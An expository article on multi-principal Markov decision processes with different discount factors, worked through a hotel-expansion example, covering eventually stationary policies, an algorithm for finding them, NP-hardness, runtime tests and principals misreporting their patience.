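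The 1994 paper proves that a policy which looks only at the current state can fall short of the best total by a fixed amount, even if it chooses at random. For Alice and Bob's hotel, the best random rule expands with a probability of about 0.19 each year and earns $13.675 million, while expanding after exactly two years earns $14.11 million. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* also finds that, for an agent that adds a discounted reward to a long-run average, random rules can beat fixed ones, and rules that change over time can beat both.

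Feinberg and Shwartz also prove that with finitely many states and actions, some best policy depends only on the state and the step number, and from some step onwards only on the state. The first part follows from adding the step number to the state, as in Pitis's construction. But the larger problem has infinitely many states, one copy of the original set for every step, so the engineer could not solve it by ordinary means if the policy never stopped depending on the step number.

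*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) goes through the proof that, after some step, the best policy takes only actions that are best for the most patient principal. The proof compares the smallest loss she can suffer from a single wrong action with the gap between the best and worst that each other principal could get from any policy. All these amounts shrink as the choice moves further into the future, but the most patient principal's loss shrinks most slowly, so from some step on it exceeds everything the others could gain.

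In the hotel example, the least Alice can lose from a mistake is $0.67 million, by waiting a year. Bob's outcomes range from $2 million to $4.5 million, so he can gain at most $2.5 million. Relative to Alice's loss, this gap halves every year, to $1.25 million after one year and $0.625 million after two. From year 2, the most Bob could gain is less than the least Alice could lose, so the agent must expand by then.

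There may be no best policy if one principal cares about the long-run average. Suppose that in Pitis's example the work objective counts only the share of days worked in the long run. Playing for ten days and then working forever is better than playing for nine, and so on for any number of days, but playing forever is much worse.

### The algorithm

Bahmani and colleagues describe an algorithm with the same structure, although their reference list does not include Feinberg and Shwartz. It has four steps:

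1. Find the best policy for the most patient principal alone. If several actions are equally good for her, let the next most patient principal choose among them, and so on down the list. The result is the long-run policy.
2. For every state, action and principal, calculate what that principal gains or loses if the agent takes the action once and then follows the long-run policy.
3. Multiply each gain or loss by the principal's discount factor once for every step that has passed, and add up the results. Find a step after which no deviation has a positive sum.
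4. Start from that step and work backwards. At each earlier step, choose the action with the highest sum of its own gain and the gains it makes possible later.

In the hotel, Alice is more patient, and the best policy for her is to expand at once. Under this policy she gets $11 million and Bob gets $2 million. If the agent waits a year first, Alice gets 3 + (2/3) × 11 − 11, a loss of 2/3, and Bob gets 3 + (1/3) × 2 − 2, a gain of 5/3. If the owners are already in year j, waiting another year changes their total by

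−(2/3)(2/3)ʲ + (5/3)(1/3)ʲ

| Year | Alice's change from waiting | Bob's change from waiting | Sum ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.67 | +1.67 | +1.00 |
| 1 | −0.44 | +0.56 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.30 | +0.19 | −0.11 |
| 3 | −0.20 | +0.06 | −0.14 |

Waiting is never worthwhile from year 2 onwards, so the agent expands in year 2 if it has not already done so. The calculation then moves back to year 1, where waiting adds $0.11 million. Waiting in year 0 adds $1.00 million and lets the agent gain the further $0.11 million by waiting again in year 1. The agent therefore waits in years 0 and 1 and expands in year 2, for a total of 13 + 1.00 + 0.11 = $14.11 million.

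With three or more principals, the third step cannot stop at the first negative sum, because a deviation that lowers the total now may raise it later. Suppose an action would make Patience lose 1 unit, Constantine gain 3 and Rush lose 3. The sum is −1 today, but one period later it is −0.8 + 1.5 − 0.6 = +0.1, because Rush's loss has shrunk faster than Constantine's gain.

Bahmani and colleagues therefore check the running totals, starting with the most patient principal. Here the totals are −1, +2 and −1, and the +2 means that the search must continue. Once every total is zero or negative, all later totals are too, because each total at the next step is a combination of the current ones with positive weights. In this example, that happens after three periods.

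The agent must calculate the schedule once and keep to it. If the engineer reran the algorithm every year, the agent would behave like the naive planner and never expand.

### Who controls the last phase?

The most patient principal determines the long-run policy as long as every principal has a positive welfare weight. The weights affect only how soon the agent adopts that policy. If Bob's weight were a thousand times Alice's, the agent would expand after 12 years instead of two. If it were a million times Alice's, the agent would expand after 22 years.

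In general, if the other side's gain is initially R times the patient principal's loss, the deviation stops paying after about

ln R / ln(patient principal's factor / other principal's factor)

steps. For yearly discount rates of 1% and 3% and a tenfold imbalance, this is nearly 120 years.

The value of controlling the last phase depends on what the earlier choices leave to decide. Suppose a buyer offers Alice and Bob $8 million each for the hotel today. Alice would refuse, because expanding is worth $11 million to her. But the agent sells, because the $16 million total is more than any plan for running the hotel can earn. Alice then has no decisions left to control.

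When the most patient principal is indifferent, the next most patient decides. Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, prove that if all principals receive the same reward, only the 2S − 1 most patient can influence the last phase, where S is the number of states. Two policies that are equally good at that many different discount factors are equally good at all of them. The hotel has two states, so if it had a hundred owners with different discount factors, at most three could influence the last phase, though all hundred could still affect the early years.

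Carmon and Shwartz extend the method to infinitely many discount factors, but only if there is a highest one below 1 and the others can be listed in descending order. A population whose factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives period t a weight of 1/(1 + t). It has no highest factor, so the theorem doesn't show whether its best policy eventually stops changing over time.

They also give a discount function for which the best policy never settles into one fixed choice in each state. The weight on rewards shrinks by a constant factor each period, except that every sixth period counts double. From its home state, an agent can take a two-step loop with a reward of 3 or a four-step loop with a reward of 4, received at the start of the loop. With a factor of 0.7, the best plan alternates between the loops forever, so that the agent starts the four-step loop on every date that counts double.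 A finite group whose members discount at constant rates cannot produce such a function.

### How much computation it takes

Bahmani and colleagues prove that the algorithm takes polynomial time if the discount factors are "reasonably spaced". Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Factors are reasonably spaced if no two neighbours are so close together that the number of steps in the formula above becomes very large. Factors rounded to three decimal places always meet this condition.

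In the bad case, the agent has a choice in only one state. Staying there earns the first principal 1 unit per step. Moving on lowers her total by 1/(n − 1) units and gives the second principal more than 4. The two discount factors, n/(2n − 1) and (n + 1)/(2n + 1), get closer as n grows.

| n | First principal's factor | Second principal's factor | Steps to plan, as the paper gives them |
|---|---|---|---|
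| 10 | 0.52632 | 0.52381 | 762 |
| 100 | 0.50251 | 0.50249 | 120,324 |
| 1,000 | 0.5002501 | 0.5002499 | 165,953,878 |

The last figure seems to be ten times too high, because the paper's formula gives about 16.6 million, but the growth is very large either way.

The long searches are necessary only for the exact answer, so they matter less in practice than the table suggests. With n = 10, a reward 100 steps away has only about 10⁻²⁸ of the weight of a reward today, so an agent that planned 100 steps ahead and then did anything would lose almost nothing. Carmon's rule for such approximations is to plan far enough ahead that all later rewards together are smaller than the error one is willing to accept. For the hotel, planning 22 years ahead is certain to come within $10,000 of the best total.

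#### Why the simpler policy is harder to find

An engineer might prefer a policy that ignores the step count because it is easier to store and check. But Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. The problem is NP-hard even with two principals who receive identical rewards, and allowing random choices does not help.

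The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into an MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of statements, each of the form "A or not B or C", can all be true at once. Each variable and each negation has its own state, where the agent can either lose 1 unit and then earn 1 every period after that, or earn 1 and then lose 1 every period after that. One principal has a discount factor of 0.54 and prefers the first option, while the other has a discount factor of 0.4 and prefers the second.

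The agent reaches these states after either two or three steps. After two, the impatient principal's stake is still slightly larger, so the agent should earn first. After three, the patient principal's stake is larger, so the agent should lose first. An agent that counts steps makes the right choice each time, but one that ignores the count has to make the same choice in a given state no matter when it arrives.

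An agent that ignores the step count can do as well as one that uses it only by sorting the states into two groups, one for early arrivals and one for late ones. The MDP sends the agent towards a variable on the short path and towards a statement on the long path, so such a sorting exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Ignoring the step count can therefore lower the total, and it makes the best remaining policy harder to compute.

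### The run-time tests

Bahmani and colleagues timed their Python program on randomly generated MDPs with two actions per state, on an ordinary desktop processor.

| What they varied | Range | Other settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 2 to 2,000 | Factors 0.9 and 0.3 | Time grows linearly |
| Number of states | 3 to 100,000 | Six principals | Still manageable, without the time for the first step |
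| Number of principals | 2 to 101 | 30 states, factors from 0.99 to 0.05 | Time grows steadily |
| Ratio of the two factors | 1.32 to 16 | 30 states | From about 0.3 seconds down to 0.01 |

The times for up to 100,000 states leave out the first step, solving the problem for each principal alone. An appendix shows that this step takes most of the total time in large problems. The step uses value iteration, which improves its estimates in repeated sweeps and converges slowly when a principal is very patient.

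The tests of spacing between discount factors cover only principals with very different patience. When the ratio of the discount factors is 1.32, a tenfold imbalance disappears within nine steps. Yearly discount rates of 1% and 3% give a ratio of about 1.02, so the same imbalance lasts nearly 120 steps. An agent that acts daily instead of yearly would have to plan about 43,000 steps ahead to cover the same period. Random MDPs may also be easier than real tasks, and the paper includes no test on a real application. The results show that the method is practical for small, fully specified problems, and probably for larger ones whose principals differ a lot in patience.

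### Guarantees for individual principals

A policy with a high total can be bad for one principal. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* covers the case where the engineer sets conditions, such as a minimum for each principal. The best policy still stops changing after a finite number of steps. Before that, it may have to choose at random, but the number of actions this adds is at most the number of conditions.

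Suppose the agent must guarantee Bob $4.3 million. Expanding after two years gives him $4.22 million, and expanding after three gives him $4.41 million. Under the best policy, the agent waits two years and then has a 42% chance of waiting a third. Bob gets his $4.3 million on average, and the total falls only from $14.11 million to about $14.06 million.

Without the coin, the agent may need far more memory. *Multi-objective discounted reward verification in graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Forejt and Wojtczak, 2013) studies whether an agent can reach a set value for every objective. If nothing is random, including the agent's choices, finite memory is enough when every discount factor is one divided by a whole number, like Bob's 1/3. With factors such as Alice's 2/3, the agent may need infinite memory.

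### Unknown environments and false reports

Bahmani and colleagues' algorithm needs the exact rewards and transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learning agent usually has to estimate. This causes a problem in the algorithm's first step, because two actions that are equally good for the most patient principal will almost never have exactly equal estimated values. Carmon shows that when one action is slightly better for her, the date on which the policy settles grows without limit as the difference shrinks. A learning agent therefore cannot reliably find the date. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead avoids this problem but introduces a small error.

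When the principals share the same rewards, research on learning with unusual discounting could help find the best policy. In the hotel, the group's weight on year t is (2/3)ᵗ + (1/3)ᵗ, so the agent can treat the two owners as one principal whose discount factor changes with delay. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when discounting varies over time, at least one best policy picks a single definite action for each state and time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that a 2019 attempt to bring hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning overlooked that policies need to depend on time. If the principals receive different rewards, no single series of weights describes the group, and the agent has to learn about each principal separately.

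The algorithm also assumes that the engineer knows each principal's discount factor, and principals may have a reason to lie. If Alice claimed a factor of 0.85, the agent would calculate that waiting a year cost her $1.95 million and gained Bob only $1.67 million, so it would expand at once. Alice would actually get $11 million instead of $9.89 million, and Bob $2 million instead of $4.22 million. Bob could not gain in the same way. If he claimed to be much more impatient than he is, with a factor of 0.1, the agent would discount his later losses so heavily that it would expand a year earlier.

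Alice's lie works because adding up discounted money gives more weight to patient people. A steady $1 million a year is worth $3 million to her and $1.5 million to Bob, and it would be worth $6.7 million to someone with the factor she claims. The engineer could multiply each owner's total by 1 minus that owner's discount factor, as Chambers and Echenique's maxmin rule does. The agent would then wait three years if both owners were honest. Alice could still shorten the wait by a year by claiming a factor of 0.8, but she would gain only $0.3 million.

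An engineer might instead infer patience from what people do. *What is Your Discount Factor?*, by Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, studies how to do this for an agent that maximises its discounted reward in a known MDP. But the same behaviour is usually best for a range of discount factors. If Alice alone owned a hotel like this one and expanded it at once, that would show only that her factor was above 4/7, or about 0.57. Her true factor of 0.67 and her false one of 0.85 both fit, so the engineer would need to see choices that she would make differently under the two factors.
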